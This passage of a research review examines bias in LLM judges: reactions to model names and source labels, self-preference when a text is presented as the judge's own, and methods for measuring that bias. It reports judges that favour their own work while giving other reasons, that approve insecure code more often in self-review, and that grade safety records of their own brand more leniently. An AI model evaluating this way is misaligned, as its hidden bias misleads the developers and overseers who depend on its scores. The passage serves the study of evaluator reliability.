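Popov also divided the variation caused by filenames into a part that was the same for every text and a part that depended on the text. The constant part was 64% for Sol and 63% for Argon, but only 18% for Sonnet. The figures for the human-written texts were similar (57%, 62% and 19%). Subtracting Sonnet's average label effect from every score would therefore leave most of the bias in place. Popov suggests removing the metadata before the judge sees the file, or averaging over several models and several runs.

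The way the file reaches the judge can also affect the score. Popov used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It removed the names of uploaded files, so he wrote each filename into the prompt. In that setup, including Claude's name in the filename raised Sonnet's average score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. He then had another Claude model, Opus, start the Sonnet judges and give them the same text in the prompt. The scores were 5.57 without Claude's name and 5.58 with it. When the judges opened an uploaded file instead, Claude's name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This check covered only one judge and one text, but changing the setup moved the score of the file without Claude's name by as much as two points, more than any filename did.

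### Named sources on political statements

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked judges how far they agreed with a statement, from 0 to 100%, whereas the two experiments above asked about the quality of writing. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccination and climate policy. Each model then rated all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed LLM, or to one of the four models by name.

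When no source was given, the average rating was above 90% for every pairing of a judge with a writer, and usually around 95%. The researchers call this agreement between models, meaning how far one model agreed with statements another had written, not how often two judges gave the same statement the same rating. Taiwan's sovereignty was an exception. Even without a source, DeepSeek's average agreement on that topic was 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok 2's. The University of Zurich's summary of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, nevertheless describes the agreement as holding across all topics.

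Attributing a statement to an LLM changed the ratings very little. Compared with ratings of statements given no source, Mistral's agreement fell by 0.85 points, DeepSeek's by 0.53 and Grok 2's by 0.34, while o3-mini's rose by 0.60. A model's name had a clearer effect where it suggested a country. Grok 2 gave lower agreement ratings to statements on politics and international relations when they were attributed to DeepSeek, whether or not DeepSeek had written them.

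Nationality had a far greater effect. DeepSeek's agreement with statements fell by 6.2 points on average when they were attributed to "a person from China". On international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok 2's fell by 14.2. That category covers three of the 24 topics but accounted for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person than with the same statements unattributed.

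DeepSeek's explanations suggest why the drop was so large. It gave a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China", reasoning that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 gave a statement in favor of universal public healthcare 95% for "a person" and 0% for "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system. In these cases, the judge seems to have assessed whether the supposed author would plausibly make the argument rather than the argument itself.

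Germani and Spitale describe the lower ratings for Chinese authors as a shortcut rather than hostility toward Chinese people, and suggest that they come from associations in the training data or from later training on sensitive topics. The University of Zurich summary advises users to run an evaluation both with and without the source, or to check it with a second LLM. Running it both ways is more reliable, because all four judges lowered their ratings for Chinese authors and a second LLM could easily share the first one's bias.

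### Strong and weak model names

A model's name can also suggest how capable the model is. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected answers from six capable models to 4,500 questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put either "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of each answer and left the rest unchanged. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is far weaker than GPT-4.

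The name of a strong model, GPT-4, had almost no effect on the scores. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the study's main judge, gave the answers an average of 5.84 on a scale from 1 to 10 with no name and 5.85 with GPT-4's. GPT-2's name lowered the average to 5.46, and the score fell on all nine sets of questions, by between 0.18 and 0.55 points.

Other labels showed a similar imbalance. A note that most reviewers had disliked an answer lowered Llama's average by 1.56 points, and a note that they had liked it also lowered the average, by 0.46. The researchers used a strict grading prompt that kept typical scores near the middle of the scale, so scores had room to rise. They compare the pattern to negativity bias in people. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4's name added no information, since the answers already read like the work of a capable model.

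Stronger judges may react less to labels than Llama-3.1-8B, which is a small model. Across all seven kinds of label that Xu and colleagues tested, the negative versions lowered the scores Llama gave by an average of 0.85 points and the scores OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave by 0.36.

They then looked for traces of the labels inside three open models, including Llama. Each layer of a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They recorded the hidden state just before the judge gave its score, with and without a label on the answer. The hidden states for unlabeled answers were similar to each other, while most of those for labeled answers were some distance away. Each kind of label shifted the hidden state in characteristic directions, more clearly in the later layers.

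This difference does not prove that the label's trace affected the score. Any change in the text changes the hidden state, and a classifier could detect labels even when the score stayed the same. So the researchers edited the hidden state directly. From pairs in which a label had changed the score by at least two points, they estimated a direction $v$, and then added it to the hidden state $h$ of another answer with strength $\alpha$:

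$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With a positive $\alpha$, Llama scored unlabeled answers as if they carried the label. A negative $\alpha$ removed 52–62% of the label's effect on the scores of labeled answers, for the three labels in the main comparison. Random directions of the same length had a sixth to an eleventh of the effect. A direction from a different kind of label had roughly 40–45% of the effect, so different labels seem to act partly through a shared mechanism.

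The labels in these editing experiments did not include the names GPT-4 and GPT-2. The shared mechanism makes it plausible that a weak model's name lowers scores in the same way, but the study does not demonstrate this. The researchers note that the directions they found are enough to change a score but may not be the only way a label does so.

### Whether judges mention the label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether reading an LLM judge's explanations can reveal its bias. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with a sentence attributing each text to a human, an LLM or an unknown source. They then swapped the labels within each pair. Each judge had to pick the better text and give a brief reason.

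All six judges favored texts with the human label, like the judges in Haverals and Martin's literary experiment. On the stories, swapping the human and LLM labels changed how often the judges picked the first story by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o, 25 for Claude 3 Haiku and 45 for Google's Gemma 3. Most of the judges never mentioned the label in their reasons, and none did so more than 2% of the time. An earlier experiment, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), found no mentions by GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini picked the first story 83% of the time when it had the human label and the second had the LLM label, and 61% when the labels were reversed. It explained these choices by the qualities of the stories.

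About three of Gemma's 200 explanations for the stories mentioned the source. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that audits based on explanations would miss most of this bias.

How often a judge mentions a label is a poor guide to how much the label affects its choices, so such an audit could also raise false alarms. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, Alibaba's Qwen3 mentioned it in 46% of its explanations for the factual answers, although swapping those labels changed its choices by only 3 points. Some labels both influenced judges and appeared in their explanations. Qwen3 mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations for the factual answers, but in only 13% for the stories, where that label changed its choices by 74 points.

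The reply format may be part of why the judges didn't mention the labels. They had to give their choice before their reason, and an LLM writes its output in order, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. A judge that reasons before it decides might mention labels more often. DeepSeek Reasoner, which works that way, discussed the author's nationality in Germani and Spitale's experiment. But it could use nationality to argue about what the author was likely to believe, whereas "written by an LLM" is hard to defend as a reason to dislike a story.

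None of these experiments measured how often judges mention a particular model's name. The safer audit is to swap the names and count how many verdicts change, which doesn't require explanations from the judges. Hidden states could provide another check. Xu and colleagues used them to predict when a label would lower Llama's score by at least one point. When given one affected and one unaffected answer from unfamiliar question sets, their method ranked the affected answer as riskier 82% of the time, compared with 63% for an LLM that read only the text. Most users of commercial judges cannot apply this method because most companies don't give customers access to their models' hidden states.

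### Why the effects differ so much

The results of Saraf and colleagues include vote swings of 50 points alongside rating changes of no more than 12, partly because votes and ratings are measured in different units. Suppose a judge finds two posts equally good on average, but random variation gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. Without names, each post wins half the time. If a name adds 0.2 points to the first post's score, that post wins about 69% of the time. If the name moves to the second post, the first post wins about 31% of the time. A label effect of 0.2 points therefore shifts the first post's win rate by 38 percentage points.

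Ratings are easier to compare. The table converts them to percentages of each study's scale.

| Study | Label | Change, as % of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Saraf and colleagues | A model's name, largest change | 12 |
| Popov, human-written texts | A model's name, average for each judge | 0.9–2.0 |
| Popov, human-written texts | Any filename, largest difference on one text | 8.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | "GPT-4:" | 0.1 |
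| Xu and colleagues | "GPT-2:" | 4.2 |
| Germani and Spitale | An LLM, average for each judge | 0.3–0.9 |
| Germani and Spitale | A person from China, DeepSeek, all topics | 6.2 |
| Germani and Spitale | A person from China, DeepSeek, international relations | 24.4 |

Much of the remaining gap comes from comparing a maximum with an average. The 12 points in the first row are the largest of many changes, while Popov's usual 1–2% is an average over texts on which the effects often canceled out. His largest difference on a single text is 8.5% of the scale. The two maximums are not equivalent, because Saraf and colleagues averaged theirs over ten titles, which should have made extreme values less likely.

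The measured effect of a name also depends on what it is compared with. Popov's estimates for Sonnet show that a model's name can raise a score compared with no name but make no difference compared with a person's name. Saraf and colleagues compared three well-known brands with one another, which could produce a larger difference than either of Popov's comparisons. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, most ratings were already close to 100% without a source, so a favorable label could raise them only slightly.

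Labels also differ in how much they seem to reveal about the text. A Chinese author's nationality suggests an opinion on Taiwan, and GPT-2's name suggests mistakes. The word "Claude" in a filename suggests little about a chess article, and may not mean that Claude wrote it. A judge that treats labels as evidence would react most strongly to those that seem most informative. This does not explain why Sonnet's reaction to Claude's name was favorable for some texts and unfavorable for others.

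Finally, Popov tested judge models from late 2026, while Saraf and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer judges may be less sensitive to names, but Popov also used different texts and displayed the names less prominently. No study has given the same labeled texts to both generations of judges, so his smaller averages could come from the judges or from the way he tested them.

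## Experiments that tell LLM judges a text is their own

If an LLM judge gives a higher rating to a text labeled with its own brand name, it could be favoring itself or responding to the brand's reputation. Comparing several judges only partly separates these explanations, because models from different companies learned from different data and may respond differently to the same brand.

Researchers have separated self-preference from reputation in two ways. Chae and colleagues left out brand names and told each judge that an item was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) kept the brand names but changed the model identity they gave the LLM in its prompt.

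### Story selections with no label

In Chae and colleagues' experiment, ten models each made 30 selections of 20 ready-made story elements. Every model then scored all 300 selections three times with no label, for 9,000 ratings. The scores ran from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the elements depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether they make a story worth telling).

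Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.86. But almost every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best, so Kimi's high scores for them may have been accurate.

To allow for such differences in quality, Chae and colleagues fit this regression:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{selection}}$$

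The three $u$ terms adjust for how generous the judge is, how good a model's selections generally are and how good the particular selection is. After these adjustments, $\beta_S$ is the extra score that judges give their own selections. It was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The researchers excluded those two because they barely distinguished between selections. On every dimension, at least 81% of each judge's scores fell on two adjacent points of the scale.

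A judge that gives every text a similar score can look biased in this analysis. If other judges rate its selections below average, the regression predicts that it will too, so an average score looks like self-preference. Excluding such judges is therefore reasonable, but the result depends on doing so. Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let the degree of self-preference vary by judge. The average was still 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.44). The blind ratings thus provide no good evidence that LLM judges generally favor their own selections, but they don't rule out a moderate average effect, or a larger one in some judges.

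### The same selections with labels

For the labeled ratings, each judge scored its matched pairs (one of its own selections and one of another model's, with nearly equal blind scores). It saw one selection at a time, under a self-label or an other-label. These were the average scores:

| | Self-label | Other-label |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

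For these scores, Chae and colleagues fit a different regression, with terms for the label, the actual source and their interaction. The label term is 0.43 points, which is how much higher the judges scored another model's selection when the prompt called it their own. The source term is 0.02, the difference between the two selections under the other-label, which the matching was meant to keep near zero. The interaction term is −0.01, because the self-label added 0.42 points to the judge's own selections and 0.43 to the others. Only the label term was statistically significant. False self-labels raised scores about as much as true ones, so there is no sign that the judges detected the false ones.

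The 0.43-point effect that Chae and colleagues found is about 7% of the scale, compared with the 1–2% that Popov found for model names in filenames. Chae and colleagues put their label in the first sentence of the prompt, where it was harder to overlook. The effect was larger for originality (0.53) and dimensionality (0.57) than for coherence (0.29) and tellability (0.32).

All ten judges scored selections higher when the selections were labeled as their own than when they were labeled as another model's. The table compares each judge's labeled scores with its blind scores for the same selections. The first column of figures shows how much higher each judge scored its own selections than other models' in the blind condition, before any controls.

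| Judge | Own minus others, blind | Change with self-label | Change with other-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
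| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

A judge's blind gap was a poor predictor of how it would react to an authorship label. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections lowest relative to the others, but its scores differed the most between the two labels, by 0.65 points.

Averaged over the ten judges, the self-label raised scores by 0.15 points and the other-label lowered them by 0.28, so most of the effect was a penalty for other models' work, not a bonus for the judge's own. This split is less certain than the total difference between the labels. In both labeled prompts, but not in the blind one, judges also read that the model had chosen the elements as the most useful for writing a story, which could have shifted the scores under both labels.

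The label "another language model" may also suggest lower quality. It could refer to any model, including a weak one, so a capable judge might reasonably expect less of it. Because the label names no brand, brand reputation should not affect the ratings, but a low opinion of language models in general still could. Researchers could test this by describing the other model as stronger than the judge.

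### Research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals on three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them in a uniform style. The researchers then formed 85 pairs with similar blind scores and had the judges rate them from 1 to 10 under both labels.

The self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, or about 2% of the scale. It raised ratings of novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, lowered ratings of feasibility by 0.12, and had no significant effect on ratings of expected effectiveness. The actual author again made no significant difference.

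A simple bonus for one's own work doesn't explain the lower feasibility scores. Judges may treat novelty and feasibility as opposites, so that whatever makes a proposal seem more original also makes it seem harder to carry out. Or LLMs may have learned to be modest about whether their own plans would work. Either way, a developer could not correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from each criterion's score.

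### Changing the judge's identity

Lehr and colleagues first used a word-association task. They gave an LLM a list of 16 positive and negative words, such as "love" and "war", and asked it to write one of two model names after each. An answer counted as self-favoring if the LLM paired its own name with a positive word or its rival's name with a negative one, so an LLM with no preference would average 50%. When accessed through their companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged between 87% and 98% self-favoring answers.

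The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which developers use to call a model from their own software. GPT-4o averaged 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. The researchers traced the difference to the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT, but the API adds no such line. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

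Because the model lacked this information, Lehr and colleagues could assign it an identity by adding one line to the system prompt that named either the true model or the rival. They ran each version 240 times. The table shows how often the answers favored the model's true name.

| LLM | Rival | Prompt gives true identity | Prompt gives rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
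| GPT-4o | Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The preference followed the assigned identity in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Gemini showed almost no preference when the prompt said it was ChatGPT. It also barely adopted that identity, still pairing its true name with self-related words 44% of the time in a version of the task with words such as "me" and "them". In models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, a false identity also weakened or fully reversed the preference.

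The effect sizes are very large by the standards of psychology. Cohen's $d$ divides the distance from 50% by the standard deviation of the answers, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. GPT-4o's 0.2% corresponds to a $d$ of −37.5, mostly because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, with a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points. The task also forced a choice for every word and told the LLM not to answer randomly, so a slight preference could produce the same one-sided list as a strong one. The figures show that identity reliably determined the direction of the preference, but not how much it would change a grade.

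Lehr and colleagues tested several other explanations. Telling an LLM "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened its preference for the other model, so merely reading the name ChatGPT could not explain the preference for ChatGPT after "You are ChatGPT". Reputation could not explain the results either, because LLMs also favored "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, when the prompt told them they were Kingo.

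An LLM might also show this preference because it is playing a role. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased left Gemini's preference unchanged and reduced GPT-4o's only slightly, which the researchers take as evidence against role-playing. But an LLM could follow both instructions by playing a ChatGPT that considers itself unbiased, so the test doesn't rule out role-playing. The distinction may matter little to anyone using the scores, since the bias would be the same either way.

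### Ratings of products and job candidates

Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates who had praised one model and dismissed another, as well as security software and a medical chatbot built on one of the models. The LLMs answered four questions about each on a seven-point scale. The researchers varied the model in the description and the identity in the system prompt, for 11,520 queries in total.

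Ratings of the medical chatbot show how this design separates identity from reputation. When the prompt said that GPT-4o was ChatGPT, it gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 points for safety and a Gemini-powered one 4.61, a gap of 0.15 before rounding. When the prompt said it was Gemini, the scores were 4.57 and 5.12, a gap of −0.55. Suppose that $r$ is GPT's advantage over Gemini whatever the judge's identity, and $s$ is the advantage of matching that identity:

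$$r + s = 0.15 \qquad r - s = -0.55$$

Solving these equations gives $s = 0.35$ and $r = -0.20$. GPT-4o favored the product that matched its assigned identity by 0.35 points, but apart from this effect, it favored Gemini's product by 0.20. A test with only the true identity would have found the gap of 0.15, less than half the actual identity effect.

The same calculation for all 12 comparisons gives identity effects between 0.03 and 0.35 points, with an average of 0.15, or 2.5% of the scale. That is much weaker than the word-association results and close to the label effect on research proposals. The effect was statistically significant in 11 of the 12. Because the LLMs' ratings varied so little, these small differences often determined which option scored higher. The researchers estimate that a randomly chosen rating of the matching option would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of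 the other option 65.6% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

None of these tests asked an LLM to grade its own writing. Anthropic came closer in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It asked Claude models to score how safely an AI agent had behaved, and told them either that Claude had produced the record of the agent's actions or that another leading model had. In fact, all the records came from a smaller Claude model that was not among the judges, so no judge could recognize its own work.

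Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more lenient scores to records labeled as Claude's, especially when the system prompt included a reminder that it was Claude. Brand reputation alone probably doesn't explain this, since it should raise scores with or without the reminder. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the label effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was under 0.1 and not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favoritism in three of four versions of the test. The smaller effects in stronger models are encouraging, but the tests covered only one company's models and one kind of task.

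### Ordinary grading

In ordinary grading, a judge receives a question and one or more responses and isn't told whether it wrote any of them. Chae and colleagues' blind condition is the closest to this, and it showed no clear evidence of self-preference. But the selections in that condition contained no prose written by the models. A judge that reads a full response might recognize its own style or favor familiar phrasing, and Chae and colleagues note that nobody has shown whether such cues affect judges the way an explicit label does.

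The results of the identity experiments apply to a judge only if it has information about both which model it is and which model produced the response or product. A judge called through an API may lack information about its own identity. This might help explain why own-company filenames had so little effect in Popov's experiment, although his judges were much newer than GPT-4o and may have been able to identify themselves without a system prompt. A developer can accidentally supply both, for example by reusing a chatbot's system prompt for grading and leaving model names in the files.

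### Self-review and self-refinement

Authorship is much harder to hide when an LLM reviews something it has just written. In self-refinement, an LLM drafts a response, criticizes it and revises it, often several times. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng list self-refinement among the methods in which one LLM is both the judge and the model under evaluation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Chae and colleagues cite a finding by Wenda Xu and colleagues that self-refinement amplifies self-preference.

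A self-refinement prompt doesn't need the words "you wrote this", because the draft already appears in the conversation as the LLM's own reply. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared this implicit cue with explicit labels. Ten LLMs wrote fixes for software problems and rated them from 0 to 10. Depending on the condition, the fix appeared as text from the user in a new conversation, as the LLM's own earlier reply, or in the same reply as the rating.

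Where the fix appeared in the conversation affected ratings more than any statement about who wrote it. When the fix came from the user, calling it the LLM's own work or another model's usually changed an LLM's average rating by less than half a point. Ratings were often much more favorable when the fix appeared as the LLM's own reply, and in one test LLMs were five times as likely to approve insecure code presented this way.

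Half a point is 5% of that scale, so this result does not contradict Chae and colleagues. Their label effect was 7% of the scale for story selections and 2% for research proposals. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of explicit wording weak compared with that of the conversation's structure, but it could still be large enough to change the ranking of closely matched responses.

The implicit cue also made ratings less accurate. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fixes appeared as GPT-5's earlier replies and to 89% when it wrote and rated them in one reply, mainly because faulty fixes gained more points than working ones. GPT-5 rated the same fixes more accurately in a new conversation, so an inability to spot certain errors cannot explain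 the drop.

The bias was usually strongest when the LLM had actually written the fix. When Khullar and colleagues placed one model's code in another model's earlier reply, the bias often shrank or disappeared. The LLMs therefore seem to react partly to the text itself, unlike Chae and colleagues' judges, who responded to false self-labels as strongly as to true ones. A developer who tests self-review on code from another source could underestimate the bias.

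Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a related effect on whether an LLM revises an answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received what looked like another LLM's advice and could change its answer. It switched 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when the researchers had hidden it. When they attributed the visible answer to another LLM, seeing it no longer made the model stick to it. The model switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Telling a model who wrote an answer may be better at cancelling the cue from the conversation than at creating a bias in a new conversation.

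Marking an answer as an LLM's own does not always make the LLM favor it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied groups of LLMs that exchange answers and revise them. The LLMs deferred to other models' answers far more often than they stuck to their own. Removing the markers showing which answers were their own reduced both tendencies.

For self-refinement, the simplest precaution is to send each draft in a new conversation as text from the user, without naming its author. Khullar and colleagues found that this avoids most of the inflated ratings. The developer has to copy the original task and any other information the reviewer needs into the new conversation, but not the earlier exchange that shows who wrote the draft.

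## Measurements of self-preference when names are hidden

Presenting a draft in a new conversation hides who wrote it, but the draft keeps its author's style and mistakes. An LLM judge could therefore favor its own work without being told which work is its own. Researchers test for this by removing all names and comparing a judge's ratings of its own answers with its ratings of other models' answers. Many judges rate their own answers higher. This is a bias only if those answers aren't better, which is hard to establish for open-ended questions because they have no answer key.

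### When a judge is right to prefer itself

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all of which have an answer key. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges that solved more of the problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three sets of questions, and those choices were usually correct. On math problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was correct in 96.6% of the cases in which it chose that answer.

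That percentage can be high even if the judge is biased. If a strong model has the correct answer in 95 of 100 such pairs, it would be right 95% of the time by always choosing itself, without reading either answer. The other five pairs, where its own answer is wrong and its rival's is right, are a better test of the judge. In pairs like these five, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on the math problems and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. On both sets, the rate was generally higher in stronger models, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

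### Gold-standard judgments

For open-ended questions, researchers need a substitute for the answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), which they call the gold judgment. Their DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judgment gives the same answers. If $\delta$ is the true difference in quality between two answers, $b$ is the judge's bias toward its own, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns a difference into a probability of winning, then

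$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\,[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all questions. With no bias the two terms cancel, however good or bad the answers are.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins. Under the gold judgment it won 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Llama gave itself 50.0% of the wins but won 45.5% under the gold judgment, for a score of +4.5. Comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest that Qwen slightly favored itself, because Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%.

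The smallest models had the highest scores, up to 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B against the same Llama model. A model can score that high without favoring its own responses. If a small model deserves 8% of the wins but picks winners at random, it will give itself about 50%, for a DBG score of about 42 points.

The method also depends on the outside models being right. On 100 pairs of answers, the gold judgment agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The stronger model's win rate was 66% under the gold judgment and 63% under the annotators' judgments. With so few pairs, the three-point gap could be chance. But a three-point error in the gold judgment would be enough to produce Qwen2.5-14B's DBG score, which was 2.1 points.

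Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people instead. Nine models responded to 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 responses. The researchers then fit a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\text{judge's score} = \delta_j + \beta_j \cdot \text{human score} + \gamma_j \cdot \text{self} + \lambda_j \cdot \text{family}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is how lenient judge $j$ is, $\beta_j$ is how closely it follows the human scores, $\gamma_j$ is how much it adds to the scores of its own responses, and $\lambda_j$ is how much it adds to those of other models from the same family. In the paper's illustration, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, so a response that people rate 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if it didn't.

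GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the human scores predicted, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their families. The effects were only around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models' average scores were so close that this could change their ranking.

This method assumes that people and LLM judges have the same tastes in everything except authorship. If a judge likes some feature more than people do, and its own responses have that feature, the regression counts that taste as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked response length and found it made almost no difference, but they couldn't check every feature.

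Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. When both answers came from other models, it chose a designated one both times in 43.4% of pairs. The difference, 30.7 percentage points, is its measured bias. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight judges significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias.

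Subtracting the second percentage corrects for judges that often change their verdict when the order changes, but it doesn't remove errors in the quality scores. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, a fair Claude will choose other models' answers more often and seem biased against itself.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

When a model answers a question wrongly, it is probably also a poor judge of answers to that question. It may choose at random, or it may choose the wrong answer because it judges it correct, regardless of who wrote it. Either way, the model can choose its own wrong answer without favoring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues devised a test for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026).

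They started with cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and recorded the probability $s$ that the judge would vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability again. The self-preference is the difference:

$$\Delta = s(\text{own worse answer}) - s(\text{another model's worse answer})$$

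The table shows some of the results. The fourth column is the third minus the last.

| Judge | Test | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple choice | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
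| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a DBG score of 41.7, chose essentially at random. GPT-4 chose other models' worse summaries more often than its own.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to four earlier studies, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. They concluded that uncertainty on hard questions accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. Under the test, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

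The 89.6% matches the average percentage reduction over the 50 combinations of judge and test in the paper's results, leaving out the news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100%, because the judge preferred other models' worse answers to its own. Counting them as 100% lowers the average to about 85%. More importantly, the reduction is measured from all of the judge's votes for its own worse answers, and even a fair judge casts some of those by mistake. The percentage is therefore evidence that the earlier measure was poor, but not that the remaining bias is small.

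The difference is large for some judges. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it rose with model size on the multiple-choice questions, from 2.8 points for the 3B model, through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1, to 19.3 for the 72B model. The average also includes many small models that few people would now use as judges.

A replacement answer may also be worse than the judge's own, which would exaggerate the measured bias. For example, a large model's rare mistakes could be more convincing than other models' mistakes on the same question. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, once using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge and once using only models of similar overall accuracy. Both checks gave consistent but noisier results. The method could also understate the bias if some replacements came from the judge's own family, because the subtraction would then remove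 part of any preference for that family.

The test also casts doubt on having judges write out a long chain of reasoning first as a remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. With replacement answers as the baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

### Comparing judges on the same answer

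Another approach is to have different judges rate the same answer. If the model that wrote the answer rates it higher than outside judges do, the answer's quality can't explain the gap.

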